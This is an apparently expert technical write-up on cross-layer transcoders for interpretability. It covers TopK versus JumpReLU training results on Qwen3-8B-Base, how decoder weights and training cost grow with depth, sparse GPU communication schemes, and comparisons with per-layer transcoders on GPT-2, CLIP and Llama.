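BatchTopK did well in training, with an FVU of 26.98 percent, but its FVU worsened by two points when fixed thresholds replaced the ranking. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to how they estimate the thresholds. For each feature, they average the lowest activation that the ranking kept in each batch, and they can use only batches in which the feature fired. Features tend to fire in bursts, so each feature was unusually active in those batches. The thresholds are therefore too high, particularly for rare features, and L0 falls from 360 to 289.

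Sharing the total among layers improved FVU by 0.57 points, while sharing it among tokens as well improved FVU by only about 0.1 points over Cross-Layer TopK. The comparison is rough because one number comes from training data and the other from validation data, but it suggests that differences in difficulty between layers matter more than differences between tokens.

### Which layers get the features

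FVU varied widely across layers with Per-Layer TopK. With 10 features in every layer, it was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, above 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and below 4 percent in the last layer.

Cross-Layer TopK shifted active features towards the middle layers, which were harder to reconstruct. Most layers from 10 to 22 had between 12 and 14 active features per token, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. In layers 5 to 27, the number of active features in a layer had a correlation of 0.85 with its FVU under Per-Layer TopK. The number then fell steadily towards the end of the network, reaching 0.9 in layer 36.

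The early layers don't fit this pattern. Layer 3 was easy to reconstruct and still got 13.8 features. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to how easily features can write to later layers. Lange and colleagues had already linked that ease to a similar concentration of features in the early layers of GPT-2. An active feature in layer 3 can help reconstruct 34 outputs, compared with only one for a feature in layer 36.

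The scoring rule may add to this effect. A feature in layer 1 has 36 decoder vectors, while a feature in layer 36 has one. At the start of training, when all decoder weights are drawn from the same random range, the layer 1 feature's joint norm is about $\sqrt{36} = 6$ times as large, so with equal inputs its score is also about six times as high. Training can correct this difference, but the final allocation may not depend only on how many features each layer needs.

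Cross-Layer TopK reconstructed the last nine layers worse than Per-Layer TopK but the other 27 better. The largest gain was 2.0 points, in layer 1, and the hardest layers gained 1.3 to 1.6 points. The largest loss was 2.2 points, in layer 35. Reconstruction improved on average, but the late layers may matter more than their weight in the average to a researcher who studies how a model produces its final output.

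JumpReLU, which also leaves the allocation to training, produced the same general shape but with much larger differences between layers. Layers ranged from 1.35 to 28.5 active features, again with the peak in layer 16. The Cross-Layer TopK rule alone therefore doesn't explain why the middle layers have more active features, at least in this model.

### How much the JumpReLU result tells

JumpReLU has by far the worst FVU in the table, even though it uses the most features. However, Zhuo and colleagues did not test Anthropic's exact recipe. Their JumpReLU baseline replaces the tanh penalty with the quadratic penalty from Gemma Scope 2 and keeps Anthropic's small additional loss against dead features. TopK's five-point lead over this baseline therefore may not hold against Anthropic's recipe.

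The quadratic penalty also explains why L0 stalled at 452 when the target was 360. With the baseline's final $\lambda$ of 5, one more active feature adds about 20 to the loss when L0 is 720, but only about 5 when it is 452. As L0 approaches the target, the penalty for another feature approaches zero, so any feature that improves the reconstruction even slightly is worth keeping. The tanh penalty doesn't shrink this way, since a strong feature always adds about $\lambda$ to the loss.

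The 41 percent of dead features may likewise be a product of this setup. Zhuo and colleagues found that many features died if L0 fell too fast, and that $\lambda$ needed careful tuning to prevent this. Details of JumpReLU training can matter a good deal. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a blog post by an SAE practitioner, urges readers who gave up on JumpReLU SAEs after trouble with Google DeepMind's original method to try Anthropic's version. That advice concerns SAEs, though, and neither it nor this experiment shows whether a CLT with the tanh penalty would have matched Cross-Layer TopK on Qwen3-8B-Base.

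The different L0 values complicate the other comparisons as well. Zhuo and colleagues measured how FVU changes with the size of a Cross-Layer TopK dictionary and with the number of active features:

$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

where $m$ is the number of features per layer and $k$ is the average number active per layer. Doubling $m$ lowers FVU by about 11 percent of its value, and doubling $k$ lowers it by about 9 percent. TopK makes this measurement possible because it holds L0 constant while the dictionary grows. With JumpReLU, the two change together.

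These exponents allow a rough correction. If BatchTopK had kept 360 active features instead of 289, its FVU would have been about 28.2 percent instead of 29.0, which is still worse than both other TopK versions. If Cross-Layer TopK had lost 41 percent of its dictionary, as JumpReLU did, its FVU should have risen from 27.1 to about 29.5 percent, and JumpReLU's higher L0 should have brought that back down to about 28.6. JumpReLU's actual FVU was 32.2 percent, so dead features alone probably don't explain the gap. This calculation assumes that the exponents carry over between methods, which Zhuo and colleagues did not test.

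A higher replacement score doesn't necessarily mean that a graph is easier to read, because the score can rise when the graph has more nodes. JumpReLU had the second-highest score despite its poor reconstruction, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its 452 active features offering more paths through the graph. Cross-Layer TopK scored higher with a fifth fewer features, so extra nodes don't explain its advantage.

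The exponents also imply that reconstruction improves slowly as the dictionary grows. If the trend continued, halving the error by enlarging the dictionary alone would take about 76 times as many features. That projection is speculative because the measurements cover only a fourfold range, from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer. The whole comparison also uses a single base model, and the hard layers may be different in other networks.

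Zhuo and colleagues did not have people or models rate the features, so the experiment doesn't show whether ranking across layers makes them easier or harder to interpret. Either way, fixing the number of active features makes it simple to skip the inactive ones in the decoder. Skipping them, together with a matching division of the work between processors, made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

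## How decoder parameters and training cost grow with depth

Most of a cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) weights are decoder weights, and their number grows roughly with the square of the model's depth. A CLT for a model with a few dozen layers can be many times larger than the model itself, so it takes a lot of compute to train and is too big for a single GPU.

### Counting the matrices

Suppose a model has $L$ layers and a residual stream of width $d$, and its CLT has $F$ features per layer. Every encoder or decoder matrix then contains $F \times d$ weights. The CLT has $L$ encoders. The number of decoders per feature falls from $L$ in the first layer to one in the last, so the number of decoder matrices is

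$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

A set of PLTs with the same number of features has $L$ encoders and $L$ decoders. The CLT is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{L + L(L+1)/2}{2L} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

This factor is 3.75 for a 12-layer model, 9.75 for 36 layers and 20.75 for 80 layers.

The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base have 32,768 features per layer, and the model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Each encoder or decoder matrix therefore contains about 134 million weights. The 666 decoder matrices contain 89.4 billion weights, and the 36 encoder matrices contain 4.8 billion. Together they have more than eleven times as many weights as Qwen3-8B-Base.

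The same calculation gives the sizes of two smaller CLTs, one that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B and the open one for Gemma 2 2B that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined:

| Model | Layers | Width | Features per layer | Decoder matrices | CLT weights | Weights of equivalent PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 136 | 20.4 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 16,384 | 351 | 14.2 billion | 2.0 billion |
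| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 666 | 94.2 billion | 9.7 billion |

Features in early layers account for most of the decoder weights. In the Qwen CLT, 495 of the 666 decoder matrices belong to features in the first 18 layers.

Deeper models are usually wider too. Doubling a model's depth, its width, and the number of CLT features per layer gives the CLT about 16 times as many weights. With 32,768 features per layer, a CLT for the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B would have about 355 billion weights. McDougall and colleagues trained single-layer transcoders for this model, but no CLT.

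### Compute and memory

A common rule for estimating the cost of training a neural network is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

For each token, training takes about six operations per weight. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This estimate assumes that the computation includes inactive features as well as active ones.

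Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features in total on 1 billion tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The rule gives a similar result, about $4.0 \times 10^{20}$. Each feature has one encoder vector and, on average, 13.5 decoder vectors, each with 2,304 entries. That makes about 33,400 weights per feature and 66.8 billion in total.

Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Ameisen and colleagues assume that training reaches half that speed, so it would take roughly 210 H100 hours, or a little over a day on a machine with eight H100s. Running Gemma to produce the activations adds only about 1 percent to the number of operations.

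For Gemma 2 9B, the estimate is $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 3,844 H100 hours, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. This is about 18 times as much. Most of the increase comes from the larger dictionary and the additional tokens, but each feature also takes more compute because its vectors are longer and, with 42 layers in the model, it has an average of 21.5 decoder vectors.

The training recipe can raise these figures. Zhuo and colleagues run the decoder a second time for each token to try to revive dead features. Without any shortcuts, their formulas give about $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations for a full run on Qwen3-8B-Base, almost twice the estimate from the simple rule.

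Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that decoder weights also take up most of the memory. They found that the weights can be stored as 16-bit numbers, but that Adam, the standard optimizer, generally needs 32-bit precision for the two running averages it keeps for every weight. For the Qwen CLT, the weights would then take up 188 gigabytes and the averages another 754, which would require twelve 80-gigabyte H100s before counting gradients or activations. Leaving out momentum, one of the two averages, halves the memory the optimizer uses. Lindsey and colleagues had some success with this, and McDougall and colleagues also train without momentum.

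### Why communication can become the bottleneck

Researchers usually divide a large CLT among GPUs by feature, so that each GPU stores the encoder and decoder vectors of its own features. For every batch of tokens, each GPU receives the same inputs, computes the activations of its features, and adds up what they write to every layer. These sums are only partial reconstructions, so the GPUs combine them with an all-reduce, which leaves the complete sum on every GPU, before computing the error. Each GPU can then update its own weights without further exchanges.

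A GPU that holds one billion weights performs about six billion operations per token, whether the weights belong to a per-layer transcoder (PLT) or a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). But the GPU has to share more data for a CLT. In Qwen3-8B-Base, its partial reconstruction for a single-layer PLT is one vector of 4,096 numbers, while for a CLT it is 36 such vectors, or 147,456 numbers. For a batch of 8,192 tokens in 16-bit precision, this amounts to 67 megabytes for the PLT and 2.4 gigabytes for the CLT.

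Ameisen and colleagues state that CLT training needs the same compute per GPU as PLT training but $L$ times the network bandwidth. A CLT also has more weights than a PLT with the same number of features, so it needs more GPUs. Once the GPUs no longer fit in one machine, data has to travel between machines, often over much slower connections.

Whether communication is the bottleneck depends on how long the computation takes. In the baseline that Zhuo and colleagues measured on 128 GPUs, communication took only 22 percent of each training step. Their later reduction in computing time would have doubled that share to 44 percent if communication time had stayed the same.

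### Exchanging only the active features

Ameisen and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the large all-reduce in 2025, but had not implemented it. The encoders stay divided by feature, while the decoders are divided by output coordinate. If eight GPUs share the 4,096 coordinates of Qwen's residual stream, each one stores 512 entries of every decoder vector. Zhuo and colleagues implemented this division for Cross-Layer TopK as follows:

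1. Each GPU computes the inputs and scores of its own features at every layer.
2. For each token, each GPU selects its 360 highest-scoring features as candidates. The best 360 overall must be among the candidates, so comparing these scores gives the exact cutoff.
3. The GPUs exchange the features above the cutoff. Each entry in the exchanged list contains four numbers, for the activation, the token, the feature and the layer.
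4. Using the complete list, each GPU computes its own coordinates of all 36 reconstructions.
5. The squared error is a sum over coordinates, so each GPU computes its part separately. Only one number per token then needs to be added up across GPUs.

In the backward pass, the gradients for the active features have to return to the GPUs that hold their encoders, which requires another exchange of sparse lists.

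The list in step 3 contains 1,440 numbers per token, about a hundredth of the 147,456 in the partial reconstructions. Step 2 can involve more data, with 46,080 candidate scores per token if all 128 GPUs divide one set of features. Researchers at Google DeepMind avoid a global comparison in their code by keeping a fixed number of active features on each device. Features are then compared only with others on the same device, and the researchers are unsure how much this harms a CLT.

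Without sparsity, the new division would increase communication, because the GPUs would have to exchange the activations of all 1.2 million features. Sparsity also lets each GPU skip the decoder vectors of inactive features. McDougall and colleagues report that with software for these sparse operations, effective compute grows roughly in proportion to depth instead of its square. The number of weights still grows with the square of depth, so they also spread the decoders over many devices.

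JumpReLU complicates these savings because the number of active features varies from token to token, so the lists have no fixed length. Software that skips inactive features would also lose the gradients that the straight-through estimator gives to some of them. Ameisen and colleagues think this loss may not matter, but they had not tested it.

### The measured speedup

Zhuo and colleagues timed a training step with 8,192 tokens and an average of 10 active features per layer:

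| Method | Total | Computing and memory access | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders and decoders divided by feature | 1.025 s | 0.800 s | 0.224 s |
| Decoders divided by coordinate, all features decoded | 0.552 s | 0.451 s | 0.101 s |
| Only active features decoded, in separate operations | 0.436 s | 0.334 s | 0.102 s |
| Only active features decoded, in one combined operation | 0.355 s | 0.281 s | 0.074 s |

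Dividing the decoders differently accounts for about 70 percent of the time saved, even though both methods perform the same number of decoder operations. One reason is that each GPU no longer builds full-length reconstructions in memory. Zhuo and colleagues calculate that this cuts the decoder's memory traffic by a factor of 2.2 at the settings they used.

By Zhuo and colleagues' formulas, skipping inactive features cuts the number of operations in a step by a factor of about 56, but computing time falls only to about a third. A GPU multiplies large dense matrices efficiently because it can load a decoder vector once and use it for many tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found that the speed of loading decoder vectors from memory limits sparse decoding. The encoder also has to process every feature to find the active ones. It accounts for about 2 percent of the operations in the dense version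 and 98 percent in the sparse one, so faster decoding alone can save little more.

A full run takes about 390,000 of these steps. At the measured speeds, it would last about 111 hours with the first method and 39 hours with the last. The real saving is somewhat smaller, because training starts with ten times as many active features.

The benefit also depends on the setup. Lindsey and colleagues describe a test by EleutherAI on four GPUs in one machine, with a single dictionary of 524,288 features. Dividing the decoder by coordinate reached 47.8 percent of the theoretical speed, compared with 40 percent when dividing by feature. A faster way to select the active features raised this to 53.8 percent, so selection also takes noticeable time.

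### Training on a single machine

In March 2026, Draye and colleagues released CLT-Forge, an open-source library meant for groups with less hardware. Training its CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens of web text took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s.

With 16-bit weights and 32-bit Adam averages, a full copy of this CLT would need about 204 gigabytes, far more than one H100 holds. This rules out the simplest way to use eight GPUs, which is to put a full copy on each and give each copy different tokens. CLT-Forge instead divides the CLT by feature and uses the ordinary all-reduce, which only needs communication within the machine.

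The library starts with dense decoding and switches to sparse decoding when few enough features are active. In Draye and colleagues' tests, sparse decoding was faster below about 20 active features when the dictionary had eight times as many features per layer as the residual stream had dimensions, and below about 100 when it had 32 times as many. The Llama CLT has the larger ratio, and its number of active features fell below about 100 within the first third of training.

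Storing activations is another obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues calculate that the activations from all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B take up more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens. CLT-Forge can compute activations during training or store them in compressed form. Its strongest compression, which uses 8-bit numbers, shrinks the data by a factor of up to 3.6, with a 12.5 percent reconstruction error. Draye and colleagues say that this reduced the storage for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4, although a factor of 3.6 would leave more than 5.

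EleutherAI's library for training CLTs computes activations as needed, one layer after another, instead of storing them. This rules out shuffling tokens from different texts. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues found that the lack of shuffling made training less stable but had little effect on final quality, so small groups may be able to avoid storing activations.

The Llama run also shows that operation counts can greatly underestimate training time. By the simple rule, it needs about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 20 H100 hours at half of peak speed. It took 136 hours, even though sparse decoding should have reduced the work. Anthropic's 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B are therefore better read as the time needed with highly optimised code than as what a small research group should expect.

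### Designs with fewer decoder weights

Sparse decoding speeds up training but leaves the number of weights unchanged. Several other designs would reduce that number. The table compares their sizes for a CLT with the same dimensions as the one for Qwen3-8B-Base. These sizes are calculated, since nobody appears to have published a reduced CLT for this model.

| Design | Weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
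| Full CLT | 94.2 billion | Trained |
| Each feature writes to at most five layers | 27.6 billion | Proposed |
| All features share the maps from layer to layer | 20.2 billion | Proposed |
| All features that write to a layer share its decoder matrix | 9.7 billion | Trained on GPT-2 |
| Each feature has one decoder vector for all layers | 9.7 billion | Trained on GPT-2 |

The first reduced design gives each feature a window. If a feature can write only to its own layer and the next $k-1$ layers, the number of decoder matrices is

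$$kL - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

If each feature writes to a window of at most five layers, an 80-layer model needs 390 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. With a fixed window, the number of matrices grows in proportion to depth. Lindsey and colleagues list this restriction as an open question, and there seems to be no published test of a CLT trained this way. The restriction would limit how much of an amplification chain one feature can merge. With a window of five, a chain from layer 5 to layer 41 would need at least eight features. But a short window might also prevent the CLT from skipping some steps.

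Researchers can't choose a window length from the decoder ratios that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured, because those ratios don't distinguish nearby layers from distant ones.

Lindsey and colleagues also suggest giving decoders for later layers only to features in certain layers, or to a random subset of features. If a tenth of the features in the Qwen CLT kept all their decoders and the rest kept only one, the average number per feature would fall from 18.5 to 2.75.

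A more drastic option is to cover only part of the model. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a CLT for just the fourth and fifth layers of a chess model, chosen partly to save compute and partly because they seemed the most interpretable. Such a CLT can't replace the MLPs in the rest of the network, so its features can't explain a computation from input to output.

The design with shared decoder matrices is called an incremental CLT. It uses one decoder matrix for each target layer, whichever layer the features come from:

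$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} a^{\ell'}$$

The sum combines the activations of features with the same index at different layers. In effect, each feature has an encoder and a decoder at every layer, and its activation accumulates with depth. Because the activations can be added before decoding, each layer needs only one multiplication by a decoder matrix. This keeps the number of operations about the same as for per-layer transcoders (PLTs), even without sparse decoding.

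Lindsey and colleagues trained incremental CLTs on GPT-2 with 100 million tokens and compared them with other designs of roughly equal size. The incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs. With a skip connection, which adds a linear function of each MLP's input to its reconstructed output, they performed about as well as full CLTs. The researchers were still investigating this result when they published it. The test is also weak evidence about deep models, because GPT-2 has only 12 layers. At that depth, a full CLT is just 3.75 times as large as PLTs with the same number of features, so there are fewer parameters to save than in a deeper model.

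In the other design, each feature writes the same vector to every layer. This worked well only with adjustable scales and offsets for each target layer, and even then it did no better than the incremental CLT. A single direction may be too restrictive, since the decoder directions of most features in Anthropic's crosscoder drifted from layer to layer.

Shared layer-to-layer maps would allow such changes. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that linear maps common to all features might capture most of the benefit of a CLT. A feature would have one decoder vector of its own, $d_i^{\,\ell \to \ell}$, and the model would calculate the others from it:

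$$d_i^{\,\ell \to k} = M^{\ell \to k}\, d_i^{\,\ell \to \ell}$$

For Qwen3-8B-Base, each map $M$ would have $4{,}096^2$ weights, or about 17 million, compared with 134 million for a full decoder matrix. The saving would grow with the dictionary, because the size of the maps doesn't depend on the number of features. But all features from one layer would share the same maps, so two features with the same decoder vector at their own layer could not write different vectors to later layers.

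This idea remains untested in a CLT, but PLTs with skip connections are similar. When a feature writes a vector to the residual stream, the skip connections at later layers transform it and add the result, so the feature has an indirect output at each of those layers. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections reduced the reconstruction error of PLTs but generally did not improve their replacement scores. They suspect that the connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. Shared maps in a CLT would avoid this problem because they would apply only to what features write.

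## Comparison with one transcoder per layer

Whether a CLT replaces the MLPs better than PLTs do depends on how large the PLTs are allowed to be. The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features in 17 layers and five times as many weights as PLTs with the same number of features. The table lists three ways to match PLTs to this CLT, calculated from these sizes.

| Held equal | Matching set of PLTs |
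|---|---|
| Number of features | 10 million features, with a fifth of the weights |
| Parameters | 50 million features |
| Training operations | 50 million features on the same text, or 10 million on five times as much text |

The figures for training operations are for software that processes inactive features as well as active ones. A comparison at equal feature counts is most useful to researchers, because they have to read features rather than weights. Parameter count and training cost matter to those paying for the GPUs.

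### Equal numbers of features

Anthropic's main comparison holds the number of features constant. Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50 percent next-token match between 18L and its largest CLT on tokens sampled at random from an open dataset of pretraining-style text, using only tokens that 18L predicts correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

The figure is hard to apply to ordinary text because this selection rule removes both easy tokens and tokens that 18L predicts incorrectly. Agreement is probably rarer on the incorrectly predicted tokens, because 18L often gives no single option a clearly higher probability than the rest.

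The match rate rose with the number of features, and CLTs had a higher rate than PLTs with the same total number. Ameisen and colleagues also tried keeping the original neurons and setting weak activations to zero, since neurons are easier to interpret when they are strongly active. With a cutoff high enough to make neurons about as interpretable as features, zeroing the weak activations damaged the model's behaviour far more than either kind of transcoder did.

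The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7 percent, almost twice the 11.5 percent of the largest one for 18L, even though it had more features and used more of them at once (an L0 of 235 compared with 88). The larger model therefore seems to be harder to reconstruct. As CLT size increased, error fell in both models, while L0 stayed roughly constant on 18L and fell on Haiku.

To compare interpretability, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude two guessing tasks. In the "sort" test, Claude sees texts that strongly activate each of two randomly chosen features, then decides which feature some further texts activate. In the "contrastive" test, it sees two similar prompts that differ in one important way and a feature that is active on only one of them, then guesses which prompt activates the feature. Random guessing would score 50 percent on either test.

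On 18L, CLTs beat PLTs on both tests as well as on error and sparsity. The sort test is fairly easy, however, because two random features usually have little in common. A researcher could still mislabel a feature that passes it. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Haiku, they mistook a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 in the final digits for one that detects sums ending in 5. Only a test on all two-digit additions revealed the mistake.

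We would expect a CLT to have lower reconstruction error than a set of PLTs with the same number of features, since a set of PLTs is a special case of a CLT. Anthropic's result shows that the extra weights do reduce error in practice, but not that they are a better use of memory than additional per-layer features.

### A vision model with almost no difference

The advantage may also depend on the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, published in April 2026, compares the two designs on CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer transformer that processes images. CLIP learns to match images with text, so it can classify an image by finding the class name whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The transformer's tokens are patches of the image, plus one summary token that CLIP classifies the image from.

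The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder with a TopK rule that kept 128 features per token in each layer. They then replaced the MLPs, letting errors pass from layer to layer, and measured classification accuracy in percent. These are the results with all 12 MLPs replaced:

| Dataset | Original model | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens | PLTs, summary token only | CLT, summary token only |
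|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 61.40 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

When the researchers replaced every MLP at every token, which is the setup closest to Anthropic's test, the PLTs were ahead on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. The CLT was slightly ahead when they replaced only the last five MLPs, or only the computation at the summary token. They conclude that the two designs behave very similarly. If the dictionaries were the same size, the CLT had 3.75 times as many weights, with almost no gain in accuracy.

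The CIFAR-100 result also shows how errors compound. The CLT accounted for about 91 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers, yet accuracy fell by more than 10 points when its reconstructions replaced all of them.

The two methods may have nearly tied because image patches give a CLT little to merge across layers. In a related model with smaller patches, the CLT reconstructed each layer's output at the patches mainly from that layer's own features. Features from many layers contributed only at the summary token. Language models may have more structure that spans layers, and they predict the next token from tens of thousands of options instead of about a hundred classes. The study also doesn't compare attribution graphs, where Anthropic found the clearest benefit.

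Despite the similar accuracy, the researchers used CLTs for the rest of their work because the decoders show how much each earlier layer contributes to a later output, which PLTs cannot show. On ImageNet-100, removing the largest of these contributions from the last layer's reconstruction lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 percent, while keeping only the four largest left it at 80.6 percent. This experiment alters the CLT's reconstruction, so it shows which parts of the CLT carry the information needed for classification, but not where the original model computes it.

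### Equal numbers of parameters

PLTs are smaller per feature than CLTs, so they can have more features at the same total size. In the scaling trend that Zhuo and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B-Base, a dictionary five times as large would have about 23 percent less error. If this trend also held for PLTs on 18L, a set with 10 million features and an error of 14.9 percent would match the CLT's 11.5 percent if it grew to 50 million features. A CLT that has only slightly less error than PLTs at equal feature counts could therefore have more error at equal size. This estimate is rough because Zhuo and colleagues measured the trend only on CLTs.

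*The Circuits Research Landscape*, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reports the direct test on GPT-2 in which CLTs did somewhat better than PLTs. Lindsey and colleagues gave the PLTs 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768, so the PLTs had about 2.4 billion weights and the CLTs about 2.3 billion. They trained both on 100 million tokens. The CLTs had higher replacement scores when a few hundred features or fewer were active per token.

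The short training may have put the PLTs at a disadvantage because they had four times as many features to train on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues train for longer as the number of features grows, and more text might have narrowed the gap here.

The choice of activation function also affects the comparison. On GPT-2, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs, while TopK and JumpReLU worked about equally well for PLTs. Lindsey and colleagues found that JumpReLU and ReLU are sensitive to several interacting settings, so a poorly tuned CLT could easily lose its advantage over PLTs.

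CLTs also outperformed PLTs on Llama 3.2 1B. Adding skip connections improved the PLTs on this model, unlike on GPT-2, but not enough to match the CLTs.

These results mainly concern replacement scores, which don't always improve when a replacement model imitates the original's output more closely. In another experiment on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned PLTs with skip connections to bring the replacement model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between the two distributions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A design that produces better attribution graphs may therefore not best predict the original model's next token.

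The researchers also compared unpruned graphs, whereas people usually read pruned ones. They recommend training transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. A comparison at equal L0 before pruning doesn't directly show which design gives the better graph after pruning.

### Equal training cost

Anthropic also compared the designs using equal training compute. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs still gave better replacement models. Ameisen and colleagues themselves say that CLTs make circuits enough simpler and easier to interpret to justify the compute used to train them. Researchers train a CLT once and can then use it for any number of graphs.

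The GPT-2 test partly supports this. Both designs had similar numbers of weights and were trained on the same amount of text, so with dense decoding they also used roughly the same number of operations.

A CLT needs more communication between GPUs, so it can take longer to train than PLTs even with the same number of operations. When training is spread across several machines with slow connections, the time saved might allow enough extra training for PLTs to overtake a CLT.

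Sparse decoding makes the comparison more favorable to CLTs. In Zhuo and colleagues' sparse training, the encoder accounted for nearly all the operations. PLTs with the same number of features would need an encoder of the same size, so they would save very few operations. Comparing the two at equal operations would then be nearly the same as comparing them at equal feature counts, where CLTs have their clearest lead. The CLT would still need far more memory.

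So a claim that CLTs outperform per-layer transcoders given the same training resources applies only to a particular training setup. The better choice can differ between a lab with fast interconnects and good sparse software and a group limited mainly by GPU memory.

### A known circuit in GPT-2

Researchers can also check a CLT against a known mechanism. GPT-2 Small tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour largely to MLP neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

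In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for the same mechanism with a CLT. They used ReLU instead of JumpReLU, gave the CLT 49,152 features per layer (589,824 in total), and trained it on 100 million tokens of web text. It had an L0 of 79 and a next-token accuracy of 59 percent. The researchers call these figures consistent with Anthropic's, but the models differ, so the 59 percent accuracy doesn't mean that this CLT is better than the one for 18L.

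They built an attribution graph for the sentence about 1711 and selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts. For each feature, they added up everything it writes to its own and later layers and calculated how much this sum raises or lowers the score of each possible end year.

Several features partly matched the known mechanism. The strongest one for the answer "18" lowered the scores of years below about 12 and raised later ones, especially those above 60. But it did this almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Other features were very specific. One was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and favoured end years between 10 and about 30, and another responded only to 11.

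Some features had no clear counterpart in the earlier study. One favoured even end years when the starting year was odd. In ordinary text, the same feature was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example on the "and" in "pros and cons". Another feature favoured multiples of 5. A third, ranked 14th of 137 features, worked against the task by favouring small numbers.

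The CLT found relevant features without the task-specific experiments of the 2023 study, but Goodfire judges the overall picture somewhat less clean. The method may explain part of the difference. The researchers selected features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Measuring each feature in isolation also ignores how features interact, and the researchers note that their measure was designed for components that write only one vector.

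The specialised features may result from sparsity. *The Circuits Research Landscape* suggests that limiting a transcoder to few active features encourages it to learn separate rules for narrow groups of inputs. It describes a similar pattern when models add numbers. Other work suggests that models represent numbers along a helix, but attribution graphs show features that resemble entries in a lookup table. Sparsity encourages the same specialisation in PLTs. Goodfire did not train any PLTs for comparison, so its study can't show whether writing to many layers made the circuit clearer or less clear.

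### Why some studies use per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their method also works with PLTs, and even with ordinary neurons. The first release of the *circuit-tracer* library supported only PLTs, and its developers added CLTs later. For larger open models, often only PLTs are available. Gemma Scope 2, for example, has CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

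*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 study co-written by Emmanuel Ameisen, who was also a lead author on *Circuit Tracing*, also uses PLTs. It covers five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 163,840 transcoder features per layer. According to its appendix, CLTs are generally sparser at the same reconstruction error but take more compute to train and more memory to run. The study does not say outright that this trade-off decided the choice of PLTs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, a CLT with this many features per layer would have about 720 billion weights, compared with 67 billion for the PLTs.

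The study shows that PLTs can reveal multi-step computations. The 14-billion-parameter model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", apparently because it has already selected "accountant". In the graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". When the researchers switched off the features for such planned words, the model became less likely to correctly predict "an". Where a model had wrongly predicted "a", multiplying these features' activations by five made "an" more likely.

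To test the intermediate step, the researchers repeated these interventions while holding all other features at their original values. The effects became much weaker, so the planned word influences the article largely through other features, probably including those that promote "an".

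## Intervening on a feature that writes to many layers

In the Qwen3 experiments on planned words, each feature wrote to the output of a single MLP. To change such a feature, a researcher changes what it adds to that output and lets the rest of the model run. A cross-layer feature can write to dozens of MLP outputs, so the researcher also has to decide which of them to change and whether to let the change affect the layers in between. The same feature can seem strong or weak depending on these choices.

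To test a graph against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by a factor $M$ and replace the feature's old contribution with the new one. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses it.

Changing a feature's contribution to just one layer would be simple, but it would test only part of an edge in the graph, because the edge adds up everything the source feature writes before the target feature reads. Researchers also tend to change whole groups of features with similar roles, called supernodes, and the features in a group can read and write at different layers.

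### Double counting

Adding the feature's decoder vector for each layer to the residual stream as the model runs can count the same effect twice, so Ameisen and colleagues avoid this method.

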